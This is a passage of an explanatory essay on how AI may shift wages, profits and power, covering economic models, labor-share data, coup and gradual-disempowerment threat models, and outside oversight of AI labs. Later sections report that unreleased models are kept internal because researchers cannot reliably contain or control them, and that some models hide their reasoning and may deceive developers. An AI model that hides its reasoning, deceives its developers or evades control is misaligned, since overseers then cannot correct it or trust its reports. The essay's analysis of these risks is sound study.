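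Simplification helps people who would otherwise be out of their depth. Althoff and Reichardt rate skills and tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. If a worker's skill is d steps below what a task requires, their productivity at it is multiplied by

e^(−0.044 × d²)

The 0.044 comes from data on the pay and careers of Americans whom a government survey has followed since 1979. The next table shows what happens when AI lowers a task's requirement by one step, the most common change in the researchers' moderate scenario for AI progress. Productivity is relative to someone with the same skills who meets the requirement.

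| Steps short before AI | Productivity before | Productivity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| 2 | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 3 | 67% | 84% | 25% |

In the moderate scenario, average wages eventually rise by 28 percent, and the *90–10 ratio*, the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th, falls by 24 percent. The ratio falls by 13 percent with slow AI progress and by 33 percent with rapid progress. Wages rise most for the lowest earners and hardly at all for the top 1 percent.

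Simplification accounts for the fall in wage inequality, which would rise slightly without it. But simplification also lowers average wages by about 3 percent, because people learn less from easier tasks. Average wages still grow because faster work adds about 22 percent and automation adds 8 percent.

The model's predictions for particular jobs resemble the history of the two kinds of clerk. Engineering and science gain the most workers and have the largest falls in average pay, while cleaning and building maintenance lose workers and have the largest rises. A cleaner who becomes a laboratory technician earns more, and a cleaner who stays also earns more because fewer people compete for cleaning jobs.

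Some early data from American job adverts fit this story. Since 2022, employers have asked for less expertise in occupations that the model predicts AI will simplify, and there was no such trend before. By early 2026, the expertise requested had fallen 0.4 standard deviations further in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to simplification. But employers may also have changed how they write adverts, perhaps by using AI, so the wording might have changed more than the jobs.

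Althoff and Reichardt's other example, radiology, is less convincing. Between 2016 and 2024, the number of American radiologists grew by 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for all jobs, while their pay grew by 30 percent, compared with 37 percent. Simplification predicts both the faster job growth and the slower pay growth. But radiologists need a medical degree and years of further training, so AI can't have let less skilled workers into the job by making it easier.

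### What the optimistic case assumes

The researchers asked several language models to rate 19,530 tasks from an official database of American jobs, and didn't measure what AI can do. The ratings agree fairly well with human experts' ratings and with experiments, but they describe AI that mostly doesn't exist yet.

The 28 percent gain also depends on everyone adopting AI at no cost. When Althoff and Reichardt add the adoption costs implied by how unevenly Americans used AI at work in 2024, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. In that case AI would mostly raise some people's wages while lowering others'. The estimated costs are 22 to 28 percent of a worker's output and should fall as the technology matures.

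More important for who gets the money, the model assumes perfect competition for workers, so employers can't keep any of the value a worker adds. Firms in the model pay for AI that replaces people in a task, but pay suppliers nothing for AI that makes people faster or simplifies their work. These assumptions largely rule out two of the four outcomes in the lawyer example. Althoff and Reichardt point out that the model also leaves out unemployment and the incomes of business owners and investors. In *Study*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Althoff said the research highlights "the more optimistic case".

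In a separate model by Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle, summarised in RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, poorer people also gain slightly more. Language models raise real income by about 8.7 percent on average and by 9.3 percent for people who didn't finish high school. The gains are smallest in administrative services and among scientific technicians, where AI can replace much of the work.

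This contradicts a common argument that AI will widen income gaps. GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* warns that AI may mainly speed up well-paid work and so leave low earners behind. In Carpena and Galle's model, AI does mainly speed up well-paid work, but this lowers the price of what that work produces. A mechanic's wage then buys more, even though AI does little to speed up mechanics' own work. The 8.7 percent is very rough, because the researchers took the productivity gains from an experiment with management consultants and scaled them to other jobs by how much AI could help with each.

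### When value moves to scarce assets

Chen and Meng start from the same levelling of skill but add firms that own different amounts of data, computing power and organisational know-how. In their model, a firm's profit is proportional to these assets raised to a power, which rises from 0.32 before AI to 0.72 after.

Before AI, a firm with ten times the assets of another earns about 2.1 times the profit (10^0.32). After AI, it earns about 5.2 times as much (10^0.72). The staff of the two firms may now do equally good work, but the gap between their owners' profits is much wider. If the exponent rose above 1, the larger firm's assets would also grow faster in percentage terms, so its lead would keep growing. Chen and Meng think this could happen within 10 to 20 years, but their estimates put the exponent below 1 for now.

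The power rises only if producing with AI depends more on these assets than ordinary production does. That is plausible if the best AI is proprietary and needs a firm's private data and a lot of compute. If any small firm can download an equally good model, the power falls, large firms lose some of their advantage, and inequality falls.

When AI is proprietary, the result depends on how far firms share their profits with their staff. Wage inequality rises if

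s² × V × (0.72² − 0.32²) > W

Here V measures how unequally firms own assets, and W is the amount by which AI reduces pay differences between colleagues. The sharing rate, s, is the percentage by which a firm's wages rise when its profits rise by 1 percent. The formula squares s, so doubling s quadruples the left-hand side. The table shows the effect on the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything).

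| Sharing rate | Change in Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.014 |
| 0.07 | −0.012 |
| 0.15 | −0.003 |
| 0.20 | +0.005 |
| 0.25 | +0.015 |

In the model, the change in inequality switches direction at a sharing rate of about 0.17. Real estimates of that rate run from 0.07 to 0.25, so the model doesn't establish whether inequality will rise or fall. Its central figure, a rise of 0.005, was one of six targets Chen and Meng fitted the model to match, so it isn't a prediction. Without that target, they get a fall of 0.009.

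Sharing profits with workers increases wage inequality because workers at rich firms pull ahead of people who do the same job at poor ones. The measure counts only wages, so it falls when firms share nothing, even though the owners then keep all the extra profit. The table therefore shows which workers gain, but leaves out the shift towards owners that is the main worry about scarce assets.

### Superstar firms

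An older argument does concern owners. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, a 2020 paper by David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues, links workers' falling share of income to a few firms capturing very large shares of their markets. These firms get more revenue from each worker, so they spend a smaller share of it on wages.

Suppose a superstar firm spends 50 percent of its income on wages and its rivals spend 70 percent. If the superstar has a fifth of the market, workers get 66 percent of the industry's income. If it grows to three fifths, they get 58 percent, although no firm has changed how it divides its income. Rosen's theory of superstars explains how a slightly better product can win most of a market. In this example, the reward goes mainly to the company's owners rather than to a performer.

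AI could strengthen this pattern if leading firms use it better than others or attract the people who build it. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) found that the top firms are taking a rising share of AI specialists who change employers. This doesn't show that those firms are also taking more sales from other firms.

### What pay data show so far

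In Denmark, using AI chatbots hasn't measurably raised workers' pay, on average or in any of the 11 occupations surveyed. Most of these workers negotiate with their employers every year, so rigid pay isn't the obvious explanation. About 85 percent of chatbot users said they used the time they saved for other work tasks, so employers and customers may have received the gains as extra output.

Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't tell whether firms' profits rose, because they had firms' financial records only up to 2022. They also compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't. If AI made a skill common and lowered its price, both groups would lose equally and the comparison would show no effect. The Danish result is therefore good evidence that using AI didn't earn people a premium, but weak evidence that AI left pay in their occupations unchanged.

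The result is much closer to Althoff and Reichardt's 0.3 percent than to their 28 percent. This comparison isn't a real test, because the 28 percent describes an economy that has had decades to adjust to better AI.

American data on pay within occupations are also inconclusive. Chen and Meng compared 635 occupations in 2019 and 2023. The ratio of high to low pay within an occupation fell by about 10 percent on average, but it didn't fall more in jobs where AI could do more of the work. If anything, it fell less in those jobs, though the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared jobs of the same broad type. Generative AI was also barely in use by 2023, so the overall fall probably has other causes.

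### What profit data show so far

Income in the United States is moving from workers to owners. Workers' share fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to official figures reported in Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) shows a further fall in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9 percent. Corporate margins reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP, according to The News International's *US turns to AI productivity as worker income share hits record low* (2026).

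Most of this shift came before generative AI. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Labor's share has been between 54 and 57 percent for most of the period since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). AI can therefore explain a few percentage points of the decline at most, and other causes could account for those too. The economist Gregory Daco argues that even the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026).

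So the figures are consistent with the superstar account of the past 25 years, but they don't show that AI has sped up the trend. They also don't contradict Althoff and Reichardt, whose main result concerns gaps between workers. Those gaps can narrow while owners' share of income grows. Suppose two workers earn $30,000 and $60,000 and the owner of their firm earns $100,000. AI raises these incomes to $40,000, $62,000 and $200,000. The better-paid worker goes from earning twice as much as the other to earning 1.55 times as much, while the owner's share of the total grows from 53 to 66 percent.

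### Where the two sides part

The optimistic case depends on people being able to change jobs. When a scientific technician becomes a mechanic, the remaining technicians face less competition and mechanics face more, which spreads the shock across both occupations and keeps pay gaps small. If technicians can't move, the shock falls mostly on their own wages. Carpena and Galle find that workers' ability to change jobs can determine whether AI narrows or widens the gaps between occupations.

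Althoff and Reichardt estimate that changing occupation costs a worker the equivalent of 29 percent of a year's wages, not counting the risk of being out of work in between. In Denmark, chatbot users who changed occupation did well, but they were too few to raise users' average earnings. Licensing requirements can also keep people out of a job that AI has made easy, in which case existing licence holders might keep much of the gain that would otherwise go to newcomers and customers.

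Competition among AI suppliers matters just as much. Suppose a tool adds $1,000 a month to the value of a worker's output and costs $20 to provide. A supplier with no rivals could charge almost $1,000. If several suppliers sold equally good tools, the price would fall towards $20, leaving about $980 for workers, employers and customers to divide. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, worries about a lack of competition. Factories once bought their own electrical machinery, but many businesses now rent AI from a few companies, which could become "toll roads" for the whole economy.

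Current prices may be a poor guide to which case we are in. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that AI companies are keeping prices low for now to grow quickly. If so, users are keeping more of the gain today than they will later. But companies can raise prices later only if customers have no good alternative. The paper argues that a few firms will dominate, mainly because the best models are so expensive to train. That expense protects those firms less if cheaper models are good enough for most work.

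Finally, a shift of income towards owners would matter less if most workers held shares through their pension funds, because they would get back as investors part of what they lost in wages. But wealth is much more unequal than pay. Leigh describes a model by the economist Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, so households that already own more gain more, and the difference compounds over time.

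*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that ownership of AI services will be even more unequal. Income could then become more unequal even if nobody's share of any asset changed, because more of it would come from the assets that the fewest people own. In Chen and Meng's model, the outcome is also always more unequal when fewer firms own the assets that AI makes valuable.

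## Can greater individual reach become power over others?

A tax adviser who uses AI agents to serve 40 clients instead of four has ten times the reach, but little power over the clients, because each can hire someone else. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist, a definition they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber.

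The main argument that AI could turn reach into power starts from the fact that large projects need many people. Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, makes it in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever runs such a project has to convince these people that it is good, or at least acceptable. Those who aren't convinced can refuse an order, resign, strike or report what they have seen. If AI systems could do the work instead, the people in charge would have far fewer others to convince.

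### How needing people limits what leaders can do

Suppose a company's leaders want to break the law, and each employee who has to know about it has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 95 percent with five employees, 37 percent with 100, and less than 1 percent with 500 (0.99ⁿ for n employees). Real secrets can last longer than this, because leaders choose people they trust and employees take their cue from one another. Still, a plan that needs thousands of willing people is much harder to carry out than one that needs five.

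A thousand copies of an AI model wouldn't provide the same protection as a thousand employees, because the copies would tend to respond to a request in the same way. They may all comply or, if the developers have successfully trained the model to refuse, they may all refuse. AI workers could therefore remove this check or make it stronger than ever, depending on who decides what the model refuses to do.

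The check also applies near the top. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have needed the support of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, and that company leaders have needed their boards and senior executives. A leader who could give orders directly to loyal AI systems would depend less on these people too.

### Where this stops being about augmentation

Augmentation by itself has mixed effects on this check. If AI lets each employee do four times as much, a project that needed 100 people needs only 25. In the example above, the chance that nobody reports the crime rises from 37 to 78 percent. But the project also depends more on each remaining employee. If ten people resign in protest, the project loses 40 percent of its staff instead of 10 percent.

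The argument that AI could lead to extreme concentration of power depends on AI replacing people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range. She also said there might be nothing to worry about if AI let everyone do much more. She worries that AI will eventually do most or all human work, and that a small group will have far more AI than anyone else.

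Hadshar expects this partly because AI would make it much easier to turn money into work. Today, a billionaire who wants more work done has to find willing people with the right skills, and organisations get harder to run as they grow. With AI workers, the billionaire could buy more computing power and run more copies. Hadshar also expects these copies to coordinate much better than people do. But current agents still coordinate rather poorly.

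### Who could end up with the power

Writers on this subject describe several ways power could become concentrated, which differ in who gains it and whether anyone has to plan the concentration.

| | Who gains power | Does anyone have to plan it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | A company leader, head of state or group of officers | Yes |
| Economic dominance | The company or country with the best AI | No |
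| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps no person at all | No |

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* summarises work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, who think the people most likely to use AI to seize power are the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Even a dictator now relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and many constitutional safeguards work only because these people can refuse orders. If AI systems that answered to one person took over their jobs, those safeguards could stop working even if they remained law. Government bodies might also lack the technical skill to check what a leading AI company had built.

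Davidson and colleagues suggest that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so weak institutions could help create the motive. Such opportunities have been rare in mature democracies. Hadshar notes that these countries almost never have coups, and that few slide all the way into dictatorship. This record is reassuring only if leaders still need other people's help, as they did throughout the period it covers.

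One objection is that armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Hadshar replied in the interview that this slowness makes her more worried, because an organisation with little experience of vetting AI might suddenly have to hurry if a rival state moved first. Military projects can move quickly, as the Manhattan Project did in only four or five years. That's a fair reason not to rely on slowness alone, but slow adoption still gives legislators and courts more time to set rules.

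Hadshar puts more weight than Davidson does on wealth and on people's ability to understand what is happening. In the most extreme economic case, one company or country outgrows everyone else. No company today earns as much as 1 percent of world output. If one started at 1 percent and grew by 50 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, it would account for half of world output in a little over 12 years. It would have to keep its growth lead the whole time, and the rest of the world would have to gain almost nothing from AI.

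A less extreme possibility is that governments stop needing their citizens' work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have educated people and given them political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. It compares a future state funded by taxes from AI companies to states funded by oil, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

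Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it has a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy. Its democracy may have stayed healthy because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. But Hadshar points out that Norway gets only about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, compared with about 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. If the share of revenue from one source is what matters, strong institutions might not be enough in a country that got nearly all of its revenue from AI. Because Norway has both strong institutions and a moderate dependence on oil, its example doesn't show whether strong institutions would be enough on their own.

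Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, raised a better objection: retired and unemployed people can vote, although they aren't producing anything. So democracies give people a say for reasons other than their economic usefulness. But pensioners live among voters who mostly work, and nobody has seen what happens to political rights when hardly anyone works. Hadshar doesn't expect countries such as the United States to take the vote away, but she worries that elections would matter less, with parties competing over handouts while a few rich people decided foreign policy and investment.

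### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose power without anyone seizing it. In their account, firms replace staff with AI because their competitors do, governments replace officials because AI is cheaper and faster, and people choose AI companions for their patience. Each decision may be sensible for whoever makes it, but together they make the economy, the state and culture less dependent on people.

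Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep these systems working in their interests. People do so explicitly by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and implicitly because an economy that needs workers and customers has to keep them alive, trained and reasonably content. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

In their account, redistribution would replace lost wages but leave citizens with less leverage over the state than before. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on their taxes.

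People could lose influence over the economy even as they became richer. If households' income doubled while the rest of the economy grew twentyfold, households could buy twice as much but would have a much smaller say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In their more extreme case, people also struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems can make more profitable use of the same resources.

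Unlike the other accounts, Kulveit and colleagues think that power might pass to AI systems, because the work would be too fast and complicated for anyone to oversee. The owners of those systems might then lose influence along with everyone else.

### Talented users and owners of the strongest AI

A person who is unusually good at using AI is in a very different position from one who controls the AI. Even a highly skilled user depends on the supplier for the tool, and rivals can rent the same one. The engineer at Itaú Unibanco gained a lot of reach from AI agents but no obvious way to override the colleagues who had to approve the product.

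The people who control the strongest models can decide who uses them, what the models refuse to do and how much computing power each project gets. They may also be able to use models that nobody else has. Stead and Hobbs call these *asymmetries* of access, and they count hardware as well as software. In early 2026 Nvidia had 83 percent of the AI chip market by value, the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled more than two thirds of AI computing power.

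These figures show that each stage of production is concentrated, but different companies lead at different stages. An AI developer that can't make its own chips has to stay on good terms with a company that can. Concentration at several stages may therefore give a few companies power over everyone else and over one another.

According to Stead and Hobbs, an extreme concentration of power requires a small group to gain power through AI, use it to disempower most people, and entrench its position so firmly that nobody can reverse it. Three facts from 2026 are relevant to the first condition, but none comes close to showing that the other two have been met.

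### Stronger models inside the companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. In one public sign of this, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

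A few thousand employees can therefore use AI capabilities that nobody else can buy. The sources were anonymous and the reporting doesn't measure this gap in access, so it is hard to tell how many months of progress it represents. If the companies did stop releasing their best models, the gap could grow with each new one.

According to Mills's sources, the models are being held back because researchers can't reliably contain or control them in tests. A system that may deceive its own developers would be dangerous for anyone trying to use it to seize power, and Hadshar lists fear of such systems among the reasons power might stay distributed. But a company that keeps a model internal for good safety reasons may still gain an advantage over everyone else. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

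The article is also an example of the check that AI could remove. Outsiders know about the dispute because employees discussed it with a reporter. Some of them said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. If AI had done those employees' jobs, there might have been nobody to tell the reporter about the dispute.

### What an OpenAI researcher can use

According to the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. Over a year of 250 working days, that would be $600,000, which very few people or small firms could afford. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. These figures use the prices OpenAI charges its customers, so the usage probably costs the company less.

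The amount has been growing very fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* uses the same kind of price-based measure. Six more months of doubling would take the median researcher to about $154,000 of use a day. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI would soon run short of computing power, but the growth rate shows how quickly a gap between insiders and outsiders can open.

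This is good evidence that AI extends some people's abilities more than others', but weak evidence that it gives them power over others. A researcher with a large AI budget can run more experiments, but the budget belongs to OpenAI, which can withdraw it. If the spending gives anyone power over others, it is mainly the people who allocate the computing resources.

OpenAI also still needs its researchers. In October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a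 system. Its researchers can therefore still object or leave. That could change, since the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

The third fact concerns formal control of a company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the structure Anthropic set out before it sold shares to the public in November. The important parts are these:

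| Type of share | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, the founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of the vote, however many shares exist |
| Class F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide |
| Class T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of a majority of the board |
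| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

If most of the founders agree, they can outvote every other shareholder combined. Anthropic's filing warns that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. If most of the founders can't agree, their special share follows the public vote. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

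The structure separates control from wealth almost completely. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven founders each own about 1.4 percent of the company, or about 10 percent together. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2 percent of the company but still 50.1 percent of the vote. Someone who tracked only the founders' wealth would conclude that they were losing power. Amazon and Google, by contrast, can own a valuable stake and have almost no say in the company's decisions.

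The founders don't have complete control, because the trust chooses most of the directors. Its four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. It is harder to judge how independent the trust is in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the agreement governing the trust isn't public.

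Unequal voting rights are also common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares. Under Anthropic's structure, ordinary investors can't stop the founders and the trust from running the company as they choose, but that doesn't show that the founders and the trust have power over anyone outside it. Customers can still leave, staff can resign, and governments can regulate the company.

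### Why power might stay spread out

Power over others depends on what the others can do. If ten companies and several governments all have huge AI workforces, each may be able to do far more than before but still not overrule the rest. Many of today's most powerful people would lose out if a single group took control, so they have strong reasons to prevent it. Governments also already have courts, police forces and the right to tax, and they can buy or build their own AI.

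*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder for a supplier to control access, because the developer can't cut off people who already have copies. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. A lead that rivals can close within months is unlikely to let one company dominate the world for 12 years.

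Close competitors offer less protection against concentrated power the faster AI improves. Suppose we could measure how much useful work AI can do. If that amount doubles every year, a model that is three months ahead can do about 19 percent more than its rival. If it doubles every three months, the leader can do twice as much, and if it doubles every month, eight times as much, even though the lead is still three months. This is why so much of the argument about concentration depends on the possibility of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up its own development.

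Raschka compared open models with the best models on sale, so open models are even further behind the models that companies keep for internal use. Downloading a model also doesn't provide the hardware to run a million copies of it. Open-weight models therefore protect a small business well against a supplier that wants to cut it off, but they offer less protection against a company with a vast number of AI workers.

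AI also helps people who want to resist the powerful. Suppose a watchdog has two investigators, the company it watches has 1,000 staff, and AI makes everyone five times as productive. The watchdog can now do the work of 10 people and the company that of 5,000, so the ratio between them is unchanged and the absolute gap is much larger. But the watchdog doesn't have to match the company's output. If reading everything the company publishes and finding what is wrong takes the work of eight people, the watchdog can now do a job it couldn't do before. It might lose this advantage if the company responds by publishing five times as much. Hadshar also allows that AI could make governments more transparent and make it easier to find out what voters want.

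Institutions may slow this down. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI will transform society, but argue that the pace will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI improves. Their view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which puts AI in the same category as electricity and the internet. If they are right, an AI company that suddenly had far better models would still need customers to reorganise, regulators to approve products and officials to sign contracts. Each step would give other people time to notice and object.

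The evidence on software fits this view, since coding agents have increased the amount of code people write far more than the number of finished products they release. But organisations change at different speeds. OpenAI's researchers have been doubling their use of agents about every month, while many workers elsewhere have never used AI for their jobs. If society as a whole changes slowly, outsiders could fall further behind, including the officials who are supposed to supervise AI companies. Kapoor and colleagues consider existing institutions an important source of stability but think they need serious reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

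### Evidence and forecasts

The argument from lost dependence on people combines things that have already happened with things that may never happen.

| Premise | What supports it so far |
|---|---|
| Large undertakings need many people | Well established |
| Those people limit what leaders can do | Good historical examples, but no measure of how often it works |
| AI can replace most of them | Partial success on research tasks; the rest is a forecast |
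| A few people will have much stronger AI than others | A gap exists now; its future size is a forecast |
| The AI will do what those people want | A forecast, and current models give reasons for doubt |
| Other institutions will fail to stop them | A forecast |

Forecasts of when AI could replace people vary widely. Hadshar cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every human *task* by 2047, but their date for automating every *occupation* was 2116. The two questions are similar enough that the 69-year gap suggests the researchers had no settled view. The survey predates the rapid progress of 2026, so both dates may be too late.

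If each of the four forecasts in the table is 70 percent likely and they are independent, the probability that all four come true is 24 percent. At 50 percent each, it is 6 percent. The forecasts aren't really independent, because very capable AI would make several of them more likely at once, and power could also become concentrated without all four coming true. Even a 6 percent risk would be large if the result were permanent, so a person can take the danger seriously without thinking it likely.

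The check can also weaken before AI replaces all workers, because it depends on the particular people whose refusal would stop a plan, such as soldiers, senior civil servants and engineers at AI companies. If AI replaced them first, a country could lose the check even with nearly full employment. AI companies are an obvious place to watch for this, because they have the strongest models and are trying hardest to automate their own research.

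A seizure of power requires AI that reliably obeys the people who command it. Mills's sources describe models that hide their reasoning and that researchers struggle to control. If that problem continues, replacing people with AI would still take power from those replaced, but the leaders who replaced them might not gain it.

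## Who can check people and firms that AI has made far more capable?

When AI leaves a firm with fewer insiders who could refuse an order or report a crime, more of the checking falls to outsiders such as regulators, legislators, auditors, journalists and expert reviewers. *Oversight* is their ability to see what a person, firm or government is doing, question it and stop it.

AI can weaken oversight by giving reviewers more work than they can read, or by leaving them without the information insiders see or tools as good as theirs. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. More inspectors won't help if a company can keep the important documents secret. If the company has to publish everything, reviewers may still not have time to read it, and the company could hide damaging information among 10,000 pages.

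### A conference with twice as many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the rules, STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, though that number doesn't show how many AI helped to write.

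The programme committee, which chooses the papers, has 99 members. If each paper needs three reviews and the members write them all, each member writes about 24 reviews for 800 papers and about 50 for 1,665. Outside reviewers write some of the reviews, but they come from the same field, and the number of experts in it hasn't doubled.

The STOC committee voted for several experimental rules. No author may appear on more than five submissions. STOC also requires authors to be human, give their names, post their papers publicly and disclose any substantive use of AI. At least one author of each paper must appear in a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work.

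The limit of five restricts how much of the reviewers' time each author can take up, but it doesn't limit the total number of papers. It stops someone with a team of AI agents from submitting 50 papers, but 400 newcomers working alone could submit two each, adding 800 papers without coming near the limit. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before. It allows most authors 20 papers, but only one for people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. That rule would cut the 800 papers to 400. But because it is based on past success, it holds back the people whom AI may have helped to catch up.

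STOC's video is a fairly lenient test of whether authors understand their own paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, so a presenter could rehearse an explanation that AI wrote. The organisers worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions, but nobody asks questions in a recording. The presenter's co-authors don't have to appear.

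The video also can't show that a theorem is true or important, so reviewers still have to read the proofs. They don't have to watch the video, though they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This saves time, but it could lead them to reject a good paper by someone who presents badly.

The limit and the video reduce the demand for reviewers' attention, but only the rule allowing reviewers to use AI could increase the supply. Posting papers publicly makes using AI easier, because a reviewer can give a public paper to a language model without breaching confidentiality. STOC wants reviewers to use AI to support their judgement, not replace it. Mathematics is also a favourable case because computers can check some proofs line by line, whereas no equivalent check exists for a company's claim that its product is safe or a minister's claim that a new law is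 fair. STOC will tell authors its decisions on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to know how well the rules work.

### What METR could see and the public couldn't

People trying to judge how fast Anthropic is improving its models can't read the most important evidence, unlike STOC's reviewers, who can read every paper in full if they have the time.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, which ran the experiments on experienced programmers, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took about two and a half full-time staff, who held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

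METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could plausibly be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence on whether AI progress has sped up is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. An outsider with only this evidence could therefore reasonably believe that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled.

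METR had better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Anyone trying to predict how long the acceleration will last needs to know about those bottlenecks. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

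### Is the secrecy justified?

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason to withhold it if AI is already advancing too fast to be safe, because a rival that learned how Anthropic had sped up could do the same. But the information is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic. Without reading the removed parts, outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction protects the public and how much protects the business.

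Members of the British parliament are now questioning whether this reason applies to them. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The same day, Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but said this did not justify withholding it from a committee that could read it in private.

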